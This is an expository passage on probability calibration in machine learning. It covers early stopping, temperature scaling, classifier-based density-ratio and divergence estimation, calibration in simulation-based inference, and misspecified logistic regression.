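Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied how training until every label is fitted affects the probabilities when the true posterior is a logistic model. The family is then well-specified and the loss is convex, as in the previous section, but there are more weights than examples. The features are Gaussian, and a few vary a lot while most barely vary. This matters because the error bounds depend on the total variance of the features rather than their number.

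Their simulation has 2,000 features and 1,000 examples. Feature i has variance 1/i², the first 100 true weights equal 1, and the others are zero. The labels are so noisy that even the true posterior predicts only about 71% of them correctly and has a loss of 0.56 nats, but the training set is still separable. During gradient descent, the population loss and error rate both came close to their lowest possible values, then rose as the model approached interpolation.

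To guarantee a good stopping point, Wu and colleagues take a simplified version u of the true weight vector, which keeps only its k most important components. They stop gradient descent at the first step where the training loss is as low as that of u. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss is then at most a constant times

√( max(1, V × |u|²) × log²(n/δ) / n ) + R

where V is the total variance of the features and R is the variance of the part of the true logit that u leaves out. If k increases slowly enough with n, both terms vanish. The mean squared error of the probabilities is at most half the excess loss, so it vanishes too, and suitably stopped gradient descent approaches the true posterior. This holds for every true weight vector that gives the logit a finite variance.

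The proof uses the fact that gradient descent from zero weights on a convex loss keeps the weights no further from u than u is from zero, up to the step before the training loss reaches that of u. The weight vector is therefore at most about twice as long as u. For weight vectors of limited length, the training loss is a good estimate of the population loss. Since the stopped model's training loss is no higher than that of u, its population loss is at most slightly higher than that of u. Without a limit on the length, the stopped model's population loss may not be close to its training loss, and the argument fails.

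The guarantee is too loose to be useful for the simulation. Wu and colleagues also prove a sharper bound for true weight vectors of finite length, but even with the unspecified constants set to 1, both bounds exceed 0.3 nats, while a model that outputs 0.5 for every input has an excess loss of only 0.13 nats. At 1,000 examples, the evidence for early stopping is therefore the simulated curve. The theorem explains why a good stopping point must exist once there is enough data.

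The stopping rule also requires knowing the true parameter, because it compares the training loss with the loss of u. Wu and colleagues present the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm. In practice, people often choose the stopping time by the loss on a validation set, a measure that Soudry and colleagues advised against using.

Wu and colleagues proved that if training never stops, and the weight vector grows without limit while its direction converges, the population loss goes to infinity and the mean squared error of the probabilities stays above a positive constant. (They call this mean squared error the calibration error, but it measures the distance to the true posterior.) The constant doesn't shrink with more data, as long as the features still outnumber the examples. The error persists because the outputs end up at 0 or 1, so for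 an input with a true probability of 0.7 the error is at least 0.3.

In the simulated problem, a model that output only 0 or 1 would have a mean squared error of at least 0.10, even with the correct boundary. A model that always outputs 0.5 has an error of 0.06. Gradient descent starts from zero weights, which give an output of 0.5 everywhere, so training to convergence produces worse probabilities than not training.

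Fitting every label can also make the predicted labels less accurate. For problems where only a few directions matter and there are somewhat more features than examples, Wu and colleagues proved that every linear classifier that fits all n training labels has an error rate above the best possible rate by at least a constant divided by √(log n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand examples to a trillion. The result is consistent with the falling error rate in the CIFAR-10 run. That network got only 8.9% of held-out images wrong, so the labels contain little noise and fitting all of them reduces accuracy only slightly.

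The three-part split of the excess loss fails here because no maximum-likelihood fit exists. If the limit of the gradient path is used instead, the estimation error is infinite and the optimisation error of an early-stopped model is minus infinity. Stopping early gives better probabilities than any amount of further optimisation.

Early stopping has much the same effect as an L2 penalty. Wu and colleagues compared the two for any smooth convex loss, setting the penalty strength to one over the product of the step size and the number of steps. The resulting weight vectors are always within 45 degrees of each other, and the early-stopped one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one.

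### Overconfidence in deep networks

Deep networks are often large enough to fit every training label, and the image classifiers of the mid-2010s were clearly overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues contrasted them with the smaller networks of 2005, which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found to be well calibrated. Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence, the probability the network gives its predicted label, and measured the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the fraction of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

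On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 32-layer Wide ResNet had an expected calibration error of 15.0%. Bai and colleagues report that its average confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 72%. This 15-point difference matches the calibration error, as expected if the network is overconfident in every bin, because the gaps in the bins then add up without cancelling.

Guo and colleagues found that, after epoch 250 of training a 110-layer network, the loss on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Once a network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by raising its confidence. Deeper and wider networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing the weight decay, an L2 penalty on the network's weights, kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.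 Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes, and there are other explanations. For example, ReLU units make a network piecewise linear, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work that attributes overconfidence on inputs far from the training data to these units. Along a straight line away from the data, the logits of such a network typically keep growing, and so does its confidence.

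### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues corrected the probabilities by dividing all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With two labels, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds by their square root. An output of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, so the output falls to 0.75. A temperature above 1 makes every prediction less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. They kept the network's weights fixed and chose the T that minimised cross-entropy on a held-out set.

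This reduced the expected calibration error of the Wide ResNet from 15.0% to 2.32%. A more flexible method, matrix scaling, multiplies the vector of logits by a full matrix and adds an offset to each logit. With 100 categories, it has 10,100 parameters. Fitting them to 5,000 held-out images raised the error to 24.4%.

Fitting a temperature T with cross-entropy corrects a fault that training with cross-entropy produced, because a single parameter fitted to new data can hardly overfit, while a network has enough parameters to fit its training set exactly. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the held-out loss is a convex function of 1/T. At the best temperature, the average loss on the actual labels equals the average entropy of the rescaled probabilities, which is the loss the model would have if those probabilities were correct.

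But the divergence can recur when T is fitted. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network classifies every held-out example correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the fitted model becomes completely certain of every prediction. This can happen by chance when the held-out set is small. One of their suggested fixes is to require T to be at least 1, so that scaling can only lower the confidence.

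Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits with this property. This also limits what it can repair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes the scale of the weights from their direction on separable data, and a temperature corrects only the scale. If a linear classifier's weights have grown very large along the maximum-margin direction, dividing by a large T gives sensible probabilities but leaves the boundary where it was. The grouping loss also remains, like the 0.09 nats in the example with 800 features. Since all inputs share one temperature, a network that is overconfident on one kind of image and underconfident on another can get a T near 1 and keep both errors.

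The held-out labels also limit how well recalibration can work. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that temperature scaling and similar methods rely on a single label per example. If seven in ten annotators see a wolf in a photograph but the data set records only the majority vote, the fitted temperature will push the predicted probability of a wolf towards 1 rather than 0.7.

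### Are newer models still overconfident?

The trend that Guo and colleagues found did not continue among later image classifiers. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 models and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. These included Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which process an image as a sequence of patches without using convolutions. Within most families, larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference. For one network, the calibration error after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images. Training for longer made models more accurate and worse calibrated, as one would expect from the CIFAR-10 run above.

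By 2025 some networks were underconfident rather than overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in three recent networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, when they tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images and had a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 and 0.021. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they suggest the design of the networks, heavy pretraining, and training methods such as regularisation and data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. Regularisation and data augmentation would fit the account given here, since both make it harder for a network to fit every label with near certainty.

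A temperature fitted on clean images can also worsen calibration on corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and similar damage at five levels of severity. At the two highest levels, temperature scaling increased EVA's calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034. The raw model was underconfident on clean images, and this partly offset the effect of corruption, which lowers accuracy faster than confidence. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence, and with it the offset.

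Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested three families of large models that answer questions about images, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on medical images. All were overconfident, and neither larger models nor different prompts solved the problem, though Platt scaling reduced it. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.421 for Qwen3-VL-4B, a model from one of these families, before any correction.

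*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about everyday images with an average confidence of 0.999 and was right 55.6% of the time. Temperature scaling could lower the average confidence to about 0.56, which would make the model calibrated on average. But if the confidence is nearly the same for every answer, the result is close to the constant predictor from the first section, which is calibrated but doesn't help readers tell which answers to trust.

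Language models differ from image classifiers in too many ways for fitting noisy labels to be the obvious cause of their miscalibration. Mattei and Loureiro note, for instance, that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, and that later reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, makes their calibration worse.

### Labels drawn from the posterior

Interpolation loses information about the true label probabilities, but the distribution of a classifier's predicted labels can preserve much of it. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, divided the CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, then relabelled 30% of the cats as objects. They trained a Wide ResNet until it made no errors on the 50,000 training images. The best classifier would call every cat an animal, because 70% of cats have that label. The network instead classified roughly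 30% of the cats in the test set as objects, even though the training labels did not identify cats, and the relabelling had little effect on its predictions for other animals. Its predicted labels behaved like random draws from the true posterior.

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. If the input is a cat, the nearest training image is probably a cat too, and that image's label is "animal" with probability 0.7 and "object" with probability 0.3. The classifier's output is therefore a draw from the posterior at a nearby point.

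Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of this that doesn't require the training examples to be densely packed. Suppose the inputs are divided into groups, such as cats, dogs and trucks, and a new input and its nearest training example fall into different groups with probability at most ε. Suppose also that the nearest neighbours of random inputs are distributed like random inputs, up to an error δ. Then the classifier outputs each label within each group at the true frequency, to within ε + δ. This holds because the neighbour's group and label together are distributed like those of a random example, up to δ, and replacing the neighbour's group with the new input's changes the result by at most ε.

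For neural networks, decision trees and kernel methods, experiments support the conjecture that an interpolating classifier reproduces the label frequencies in any group that the same kind of model could learn to recognise from the same amount of data. AlexNet, an early image network, is right on only 56.5% of ImageNet test images, but it recognises dogs almost perfectly. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of dogs as terriers, though it is often wrong about which ones. The effect disappeared when Nakkiran and Bansal used a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs, and when they stopped training before the network had fitted the noisy labels. In a related experiment, they found that throughout training, a network reproduced the label noise on test images at about the same rate as it fitted the noise on training images.

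If the predictions were independent draws from the posterior, two networks trained on separate data should agree with each other as often as either agrees with the true label. Averaged over the test set, the two rates were close enough that a network's accuracy could be estimated without test labels. The rates did not match on individual inputs, however, so the predictions are not exactly independent draws from the posterior.

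A single sampler estimates probabilities poorly. If it outputs "animal" with near certainty for 70% of cats and "object" with near certainty for the rest, the mean squared error of its probabilities on cats is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, a root-mean-square error of 0.46. The best temperature for cats alone would lower its confidence to 0.58, because predicted and actual labels agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cats. This would reduce the mean squared error to 0.034. The error can't fall further because no temperature can raise the probability of "animal" above one half for cats classified as "object".

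Averaging avoids this obstacle. If K networks, trained on K separate samples, each label the same cat, the average of their outputs has mean 0.7 and a mean squared error of 0.21/K. Seven networks would do slightly better than the ideal temperature, and a hundred would reduce the root-mean-square error to below 0.05. This assumes that the outputs are independent and centred on the posterior for each individual cat, for which Nakkiran and Bansal have only preliminary experiments. A majority vote among the networks would instead return "animal" for nearly every cat, which is the best label but doesn't give the probability of 0.7.

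Averaging the labels of the k nearest neighbours works on the same principle, and so does a random forest, which averages many decision trees. If each network has its own training set, it learns from only a fraction of the data. In some of Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, averaging networks that shared one training set and differed only in their random starting weights gave a similar benefit. But these networks have all fitted the same noisy labels, so their errors need not be independent, and adding more of them may stop helping well before the average reaches the true posterior.

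## Measuring the distance between two distributions with a classifier

When a classifier is used only to file messages, an output of 0.9999 is as good as 0.999999, and mistaking one for the other adds less than 0.0004 nats to the population loss. But the first output means odds of about 10,000 to 1, and the second means odds of about a million to 1. Statisticians and physicists sometimes train a classifier only to get these odds, and for that purpose a 100-fold error matters.

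### Odds as density ratios

Suppose someone can draw samples from two distributions, P and Q, but has no formula for their densities P(x) and Q(x). They draw equally many samples from each, label those from P positive and those from Q negative, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Near any point x, the two kinds of sample occur in proportion to P(x) and Q(x), so the true posterior for the positive label is P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)). Dividing by the probability of the negative label gives

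odds = P(x)/Q(x), or equivalently logit = log P(x) − log Q(x)

The true label probabilities are the unique minimiser of population cross-entropy, so when the two samples are the same size, the odds from a perfectly trained classifier equal the density ratio. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) derive the same identity in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. Unequal sample sizes multiply the odds by a known constant, which is easy to divide out.

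The average logit over samples from P then estimates KL(P‖Q). The same method estimates the mutual information of two variables, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Mutual information is the KL divergence between pairs that occur together and pairs matched at random, so the classifier learns to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones.

### Two Gaussians ten units apart

Let P and Q be Gaussians with variance 1 and means 5 and −5. The log density ratio is

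−(x − 5)²/2 + (x + 5)²/2 = 10x

The true logit is a straight line with slope 10, so logistic regression on x is well-specified. The average of 10x over P is 50, so the divergence is 50 nats.

Suppose we draw 1,000 samples from each distribution. The two samples overlap only if some point from P lies to the left of some point from Q. For a single pair, the point from P minus the point from Q is Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 2, so it is negative with probability 8 × 10⁻¹³. The chance that any of the million pairs is out of order is therefore below one in a million, and the training set is almost certainly linearly separable. When it is, steeper slopes always lower the training loss, so no finite slope minimizes it. This happens even though there are a thousand examples per parameter, the loss is convex and the model family is exactly right.

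The informative examples are missing. The true posterior is between 0.01 and 0.99 only when x is within 0.46 of zero, and about three samples in a million fall there. Samples from the two distributions probably won't overlap until there are about two million from each.

In practice, the estimate depends on when training stops. If gradient descent starts from zero and takes steps of size 1, the slope is about 2.5 after one step and 2.6 after a thousand, which gives an estimated divergence of 13 nats. The slope reaches 10 only after billions of steps, and then it keeps growing. After a thousand steps the population loss is below 0.0001 nats, so the mean squared error of the probabilities is below 0.00005. The model is nearly perfect as a classifier, but its estimate of the divergence is 37 nats too low. Temperature scaling would not help, because the held-out samples would almost certainly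 be separable too.

### Why no sample can certify a large divergence

Could a cleverer method get 50 nats out of 1,000 samples? Many methods estimate a divergence from below. The Donsker–Varadhan bound, for example, holds for any bounded function f:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ average of f over P − log(average of e^f over Q)

The two sides are equal when f is the log density ratio, so a neural network can search for the f that makes the right side largest. The second average, however, can be hard to estimate from samples. For the two Gaussians, with f = 10x, its true value is 1, but half of that comes from points beyond x = 5, which Q produces with probability 8 × 10⁻²⁴. A typical sample of 1,000 contains no such points, so the estimated average is far too small. The formula is meant to give a lower bound on the divergence, but here it returns about 74 nats, which is 24 nats above the true value, even though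 f is exactly the log density ratio.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proved that the problem affects every method that makes no assumptions about the distributions. Suppose a procedure is given the exact distribution P and N samples from Q, and returns a number that is at most KL(P‖Q) with 99% confidence, whatever P and Q are. Let R be a mixture that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N.

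The density of R is at least P(x)/N everywhere, so KL(P‖R) is at most log N. The procedure must therefore return at most log N on at least 99% of samples from R. But a sample of N points from R has at least a one-in-four chance of containing no draw from P, and such samples have the same distribution as samples from Q. If the procedure returned more than log N on over 4% of samples from Q, it would do so on over 1% of samples from R and break its guarantee. So it returns more than log N on at most 4% of samples from Q, however large the true divergence is.

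With 1,000 samples, the log N limit is 6.9 nats. Certifying 50 nats would take about 5 × 10²¹ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit when both distributions are known only through samples. For mutual information estimated from N real pairs, McAllester and Stratos prove a limit of 2 log N + 5, or 18.8 nats at 1,000 pairs.

The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold without assumptions about the distributions. Anyone who knows that P and Q are Gaussians with variance 1 can estimate the KL divergence by halving the squared difference between the sample means. If the true means are 10 apart, 1,000 samples from each distribution give an estimate of about 50 nats, with a standard error of about 0.45. Logistic regression can also represent the true ratio between P and Q, but it models only that ratio and learns nothing from how the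 points are spread within each sample.

McAllester and Stratos suggest a similar solution for mutual information, which equals the entropy of one variable minus its entropy given the other. They estimate each entropy by fitting a probability model to minimise cross-entropy, then subtract the second estimate from the first. They compared this method with lower-bound methods, using pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables and 128 new samples at each of 3,000 training steps.

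| True mutual information (nats) | Contrastive bound | Donsker–Varadhan bound | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.72 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 10.27 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 61.96 | 104.18 |

The contrastive bound, from a method that picks the true partner out of a batch, cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.85 here. The Donsker–Varadhan estimates can exceed that limit, but McAllester and Stratos found them highly unstable. All of these numbers are best cases, because McAllester and Stratos tuned every method against the known answer. The difference of entropies also worked when the fitted models had the wrong shape (logistic instead of Gaussian), giving an estimate of 104.16. But it bounds the mutual information neither from above nor from below, so a user who doesn't know the true value can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too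 low.

### Intermediate distributions

In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named the failure of classifiers on distant distributions the density-chasm problem. In their experiments it appeared once the divergence exceeded about 20 nats. To show that finite data alone can cause it, they used a one-dimensional problem with a single parameter, a well-specified model and a grid search in place of gradient descent. P and Q were Gaussians with standard deviations 10⁻⁶ and 1. With 10,000 samples, the fitted parameter was far from the true one, and each tenfold increase in the sample lowered the error by only a roughly constant amount. The divergence in this problem is only about 13 nats, so the 20-nat threshold is a rule of thumb.

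Their remedy is to make the classification harder. They build a chain of distributions P₀, P₁, …, Pₘ that starts at P and ends at Q, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and add up the logits:

log P/Q = log P₀/P₁ + log P₁/P₂ + … + log Pₘ₋₁/Pₘ

Each intermediate sample is √(1 − α²) × a + α × b, where a is a sample from P, b is a sample from Q, and α is between 0 and 1. For the two Gaussians ten units apart, the mixture always has variance 1, and its mean moves from 5 to −5 as α grows. With nine well-chosen values of α, neighbouring means are one unit apart. Each of the ten classifiers then compares two distributions with a divergence of half a nat and can be right at most 69% of the time. The true slope for each pair is 1, and 1,000 samples are plenty to estimate it. The sum of the ten fitted slopes is typically within about 0.5 of 10.

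For the very narrow Gaussian, Rhodes and colleagues got a better estimate from 100 samples with the chain than from 100,000 with a single classifier. For 320-dimensional Gaussians, a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, while the chain was accurate up to 80. They also modelled images of handwritten digits by estimating the ratio between the images and a Gaussian fitted to them. A single classifier barely improved on the Gaussian, but the chain raised the estimated log-likelihood by about 360 nats per image.

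Each classifier in the chain trains on samples from its own part of the path, but the final sum uses all of their logits at the same x. The classifier for means 1 and 0 has few training points beyond 4, yet the sum includes its logit at x = 5. A straight line extrapolates correctly here, but a neural network may not. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, possibly because their networks shared most of their parameters, and they called for a closer analysis.

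*Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) argues that a short chain leaves part of the gap and that a long one takes a lot of computation to train. Later methods therefore let the number of steps go to infinity. A single network learns how fast the log density at x changes along the path, and integrating that rate from one end to the other gives the log ratio. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) explains that the telescoping sum is a discrete approximation to this integral.

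The integral is slow to compute, so *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates it in a single step. The ratio remains difficult to estimate when the distributions' ranges barely overlap, because it is then ill-defined. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) addresses this by adding Gaussian noise along the path, so the intermediate distributions cover more of the space.

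### Likelihoods from scientific simulators

Many scientific theories are written as simulators, programs that take parameters, such as the infection rate of an epidemic, and produce random data. Scientists want to know which parameters could have produced the real data they have. They usually use the likelihood, the probability of the data given the parameters, but a complicated simulator provides no formula for it.

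A classifier can fill the gap. Researchers draw parameters from a prior distribution, run the simulator on each, and train a network to distinguish the resulting pairs of parameters and data from shuffled pairs. By the density-ratio identity, the odds equal the likelihood divided by the overall probability of the data. Multiplying the prior by the odds gives the posterior distribution of the parameters. (This posterior is over parameters, while the one the classifier estimates is over the two labels, "matched" and "shuffled".)

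The average logit over matched pairs is the mutual information between parameters and data, so the most informative experiments are the hardest for the classifier. If the data narrow each of five parameters to about a thousandth of its prior range, the mutual information is around 35 nats, well past the point where Rhodes and colleagues saw single classifiers fail. Dax and colleagues also warn that when the matched pairs are tightly concentrated, most shuffled pairs fall where matched ones almost never occur, and training becomes noisy.

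They also note that each simulated data set usually appears in training with only one parameter value, although many other values could have produced it. A network that memorises these pairs therefore concentrates its posterior on that value, which makes the posterior wrong even for the data it trained on.

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested how often the resulting posteriors are too narrow. They computed credible regions, the smallest sets of parameter values that contain a given share of the posterior probability. If the posteriors are calibrated, 95% regions contain the true parameters in 95% of simulated cases. A lower fraction means the posteriors are overconfident and exclude values they should include.

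Hermans and colleagues tested seven algorithms, including ratio classifiers and networks that output the posterior directly, on seven problems: particle collisions, an epidemic on a grid, a queue, predators and prey, streams of stars, gravitational waves and an artificial test case. Training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For methods that train one network for all possible data, the researchers trained five networks per setting and checked each on at least 5,000 new simulations. The other methods start again for every new data set, so the researchers repeated the procedure 300 times per setting. This required too much computation for the two astronomy problems.

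Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Hermans and colleagues published curves of coverage against credibility level but no overall count of failures, so their study is better evidence that any of these methods can fail than of how often they do. The failures were worse with few simulations. They were also worse with the methods that start again for each data set, although those methods were designed for use with few simulations. Even large training sets did not guarantee good coverage.

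Good coverage alone does not make a method useful. Hermans and colleagues note that a method that ignores the data and always returns the prior has perfect coverage, much like the constant predictor that is calibrated but useless. They still prefer regions that are too wide to regions that are too narrow, because failing to exclude a wrong value is less harmful than excluding the true one.

### Attempts at repair

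Hermans and colleagues found that averaging the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations consistently gave higher coverage than a single network, but some of the averages were still overconfident. Training each network on a resampled copy of the data did not always help, perhaps because each copy contains fewer distinct simulations.

A second approach adds a penalty to the loss. The true label posterior's average over matched pairs and its average over shuffled pairs add up to 1. Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, penalise the squared difference between a classifier's sum and 1. The penalty leaves the ideal solution unchanged, and they prove that a classifier whose averages add up to 1 is, in a certain average sense, no more confident than the true posterior. On every problem and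 training-set size they tried, coverage was at least as high as it should be. Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors*, extended the penalty to other methods that provide a posterior density.

The proof does not rule out overconfidence on individual inputs, and the condition can be weak. For the two Gaussians, a logit of s × x meets the condition for every slope s by symmetry, so the penalty would not stop the slope from growing.

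When only a few simulations are practical, another option is a Bayesian neural network, which averages predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, reports that this reduced overconfidence even with few simulations, once the prior over the weights suited the task. *CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) leaves the network unchanged and uses conformal calibration, which adjusts the credible regions until they reach the intended coverage. Its finite-sample guarantees hold locally, for particular kinds of data, as well as on average. It corrects the regions but not the density ratio, so it doesn't help scientists who need the ratio itself.

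Particle physicists do need the ratio. In a conventional analysis, they sort events into a histogram by classifier output and use simulations to find the expected count in each bin. This is a form of recalibration, so a badly trained classifier makes the measurement less sensitive but leaves it valid. The ATLAS Collaboration (2024) instead put the odds directly into the likelihood in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS*, so any error in the odds carries over into the result.

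The collaboration judged that calibrating the outputs accurately over a continuous range would be hard, so it averaged an ensemble of networks trained on resampled data instead. It also compares every process with a common reference, a mixture of all the signal processes, so that the denominator of the ratio is never close to zero in the region that matters. *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production* (2024) applies this method and checks the ratios by reweighting. If the ratio between two hypotheses is right, weighting simulated events from one by the ratio must reproduce the distribution under the other.

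Classifiers can still be badly overconfident when trained on far more data than Hermans and colleagues used. Jarugula, Nord and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation*, trained a network on about two million simulated images of galaxies whose light is bent by a nearer galaxy, to estimate two cosmological parameters, the density of matter and a number w that describes dark energy. One image contains little information about these parameters, so they added the logits of 100 images that share the same cosmology. A small error in how the logit depends on the parameters also adds up, while the posterior narrows.

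In preliminary experiments, more training images, longer training and better image data did not fix the overconfidence. Neither did the balancing penalty, whose strength they had to choose arbitrarily. They therefore multiplied the summed logits by a constant and added an offset, choosing both to make the coverage as even as possible on 50 simulated cosmologies. The best multiplier was 0.175, equivalent to a temperature of 5.7. The offset cancels when the posterior is normalised, so the correction effectively has one parameter. It makes the error bars of a roughly Gaussian posterior about 2.4 times as wide.

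Before the correction, the 68% region missed the true cosmology in five of nine randomly chosen cases. Afterwards it missed three, as expected. Over all 100 test cosmologies, coverage was mostly within ten percentage points of the target. But the correction applies a single temperature to every cosmology, and it worsened calibration for one of the two parameters in some parts of the parameter range, and for both in one part.

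## Logistic regression on probabilities it cannot represent

In the example of the two distant Gaussians, the model family contained the exact answer, but the samples lacked the informative points. Fitted probabilities can also be wrong because no member of the family matches the true posterior. With unlimited data and a convex loss, estimation error and optimisation error are both zero, so all of the excess loss is approximation error.

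### A staircase and a sigmoid

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with a single input x and two equally common labels. x is uniformly distributed between −3 and 1 when the label is negative, and between −1 and 3 when it is positive. The true probability of a positive label is therefore 0 for x below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Half of all inputs fall in the middle interval, so the lowest possible expected log loss is half of log 2, or 0.347 nats.

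Logistic regression can only draw a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−ax − b)). The classes are mirror images around zero, so the best offset b is zero and both classes have the same average loss. The population loss is then the average of log(1 + e^(−ax)) over x between −1 and 3. Setting its slope in a to zero gives the condition

integral of x/(1 + e^(ax)) from x = −1 to x = 3 equals 0

which holds at a = 1.447.

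| Slope a | Output at x = 1 | Loss from the overlap | Loss from outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.367 | 0.072 | 0.439 |
| 1.447 (best) | 0.81 | 0.388 | 0.036 | 0.424 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.504 | 0.004 | 0.508 |
| True posterior | jumps from 0.5 to 1 | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |

A steeper sigmoid fits better where the label is certain and worse where both labels are equally likely. The best compromise has an excess loss of 0.078 nats and a root-mean-square error of 0.15 in the probabilities. More training examples would not reduce either number. The predicted labels are still right 75% of the time, the most any classifier can achieve here, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem.

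A calibration test would reveal the error. Each x has its own output, so the label frequency at a given output is the height of the staircase at that x. When the model outputs 0.80, the label is positive half the time; when it outputs 0.82, the label is always positive. The model is overconfident for outputs between 0.5 and 0.81 and underconfident above that, and the average gap between output and frequency is 0.12. Błasiok and colleagues use this example to counter a common belief, which the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, stated as fact: that logistic regression returns well-calibrated predictions by default because it optimises log loss directly. In this example the family contains a perfectly calibrated model, the flat line at 0.5, but its loss is 0.693 and minimising cross-entropy selects a different model.

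Temperature scaling cannot help, because it only changes the slope, and the slope is already the best one.

### The closest member of the family

The entropy of the labels is the same for every model, so the model in a family with the lowest population cross-entropy is also the closest to the true probabilities in KL divergence. The sigmoid with slope 1.447 is the closest sigmoid to the staircase in this sense.

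As the sample grows, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to this closest member under fairly general conditions. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Huber found in 1967 that the estimate converges even when the model is wrong, Akaike linked the limit to KL divergence five years later, and White developed the theory in 1982. *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) reports that White gave conditions under which the limit exists and is unique, and under which the estimate is normally distributed around it. White called it the "minimum ignorance" estimator. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that maximum likelihood is advisable even when the model is misspecified. That is reasonable advice for someone who has to stay within the family, but the closest member can still be far from the true probabilities.

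The logistic regression model closest to the true posterior matches the posterior's average and its covariance with each feature. The derivative of the loss with respect to the offset is the average of q − y, where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The derivative with respect to a weight is the average of (q − y) times that weight's feature. Both are zero at the minimum, so the average prediction equals the overall frequency of the positive label, which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call global balance, and the prediction errors are uncorrelated with every feature. In the example, the average of x times the output is 0.5, the same as the average of x times the label. The average error can still be nonzero at a particular x or a particular output.

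Unlike in a well-specified family, the closest member also depends on where the inputs fall. If the staircase stayed the same but all inputs fell between −1 and 1, the best slope would be 0. If they all fell outside that range, the classes would be linearly separable and the best slope would be infinite. Logistic models fitted to two populations can therefore disagree even if both populations have the same posterior and the data are unlimited.

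### When minimising a loss gives calibration

Błasiok and colleagues then asked what property weaker than matching the posterior guarantees that a model is calibrated. Their answer applies to every strictly proper loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error. A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the model reports the true probability.

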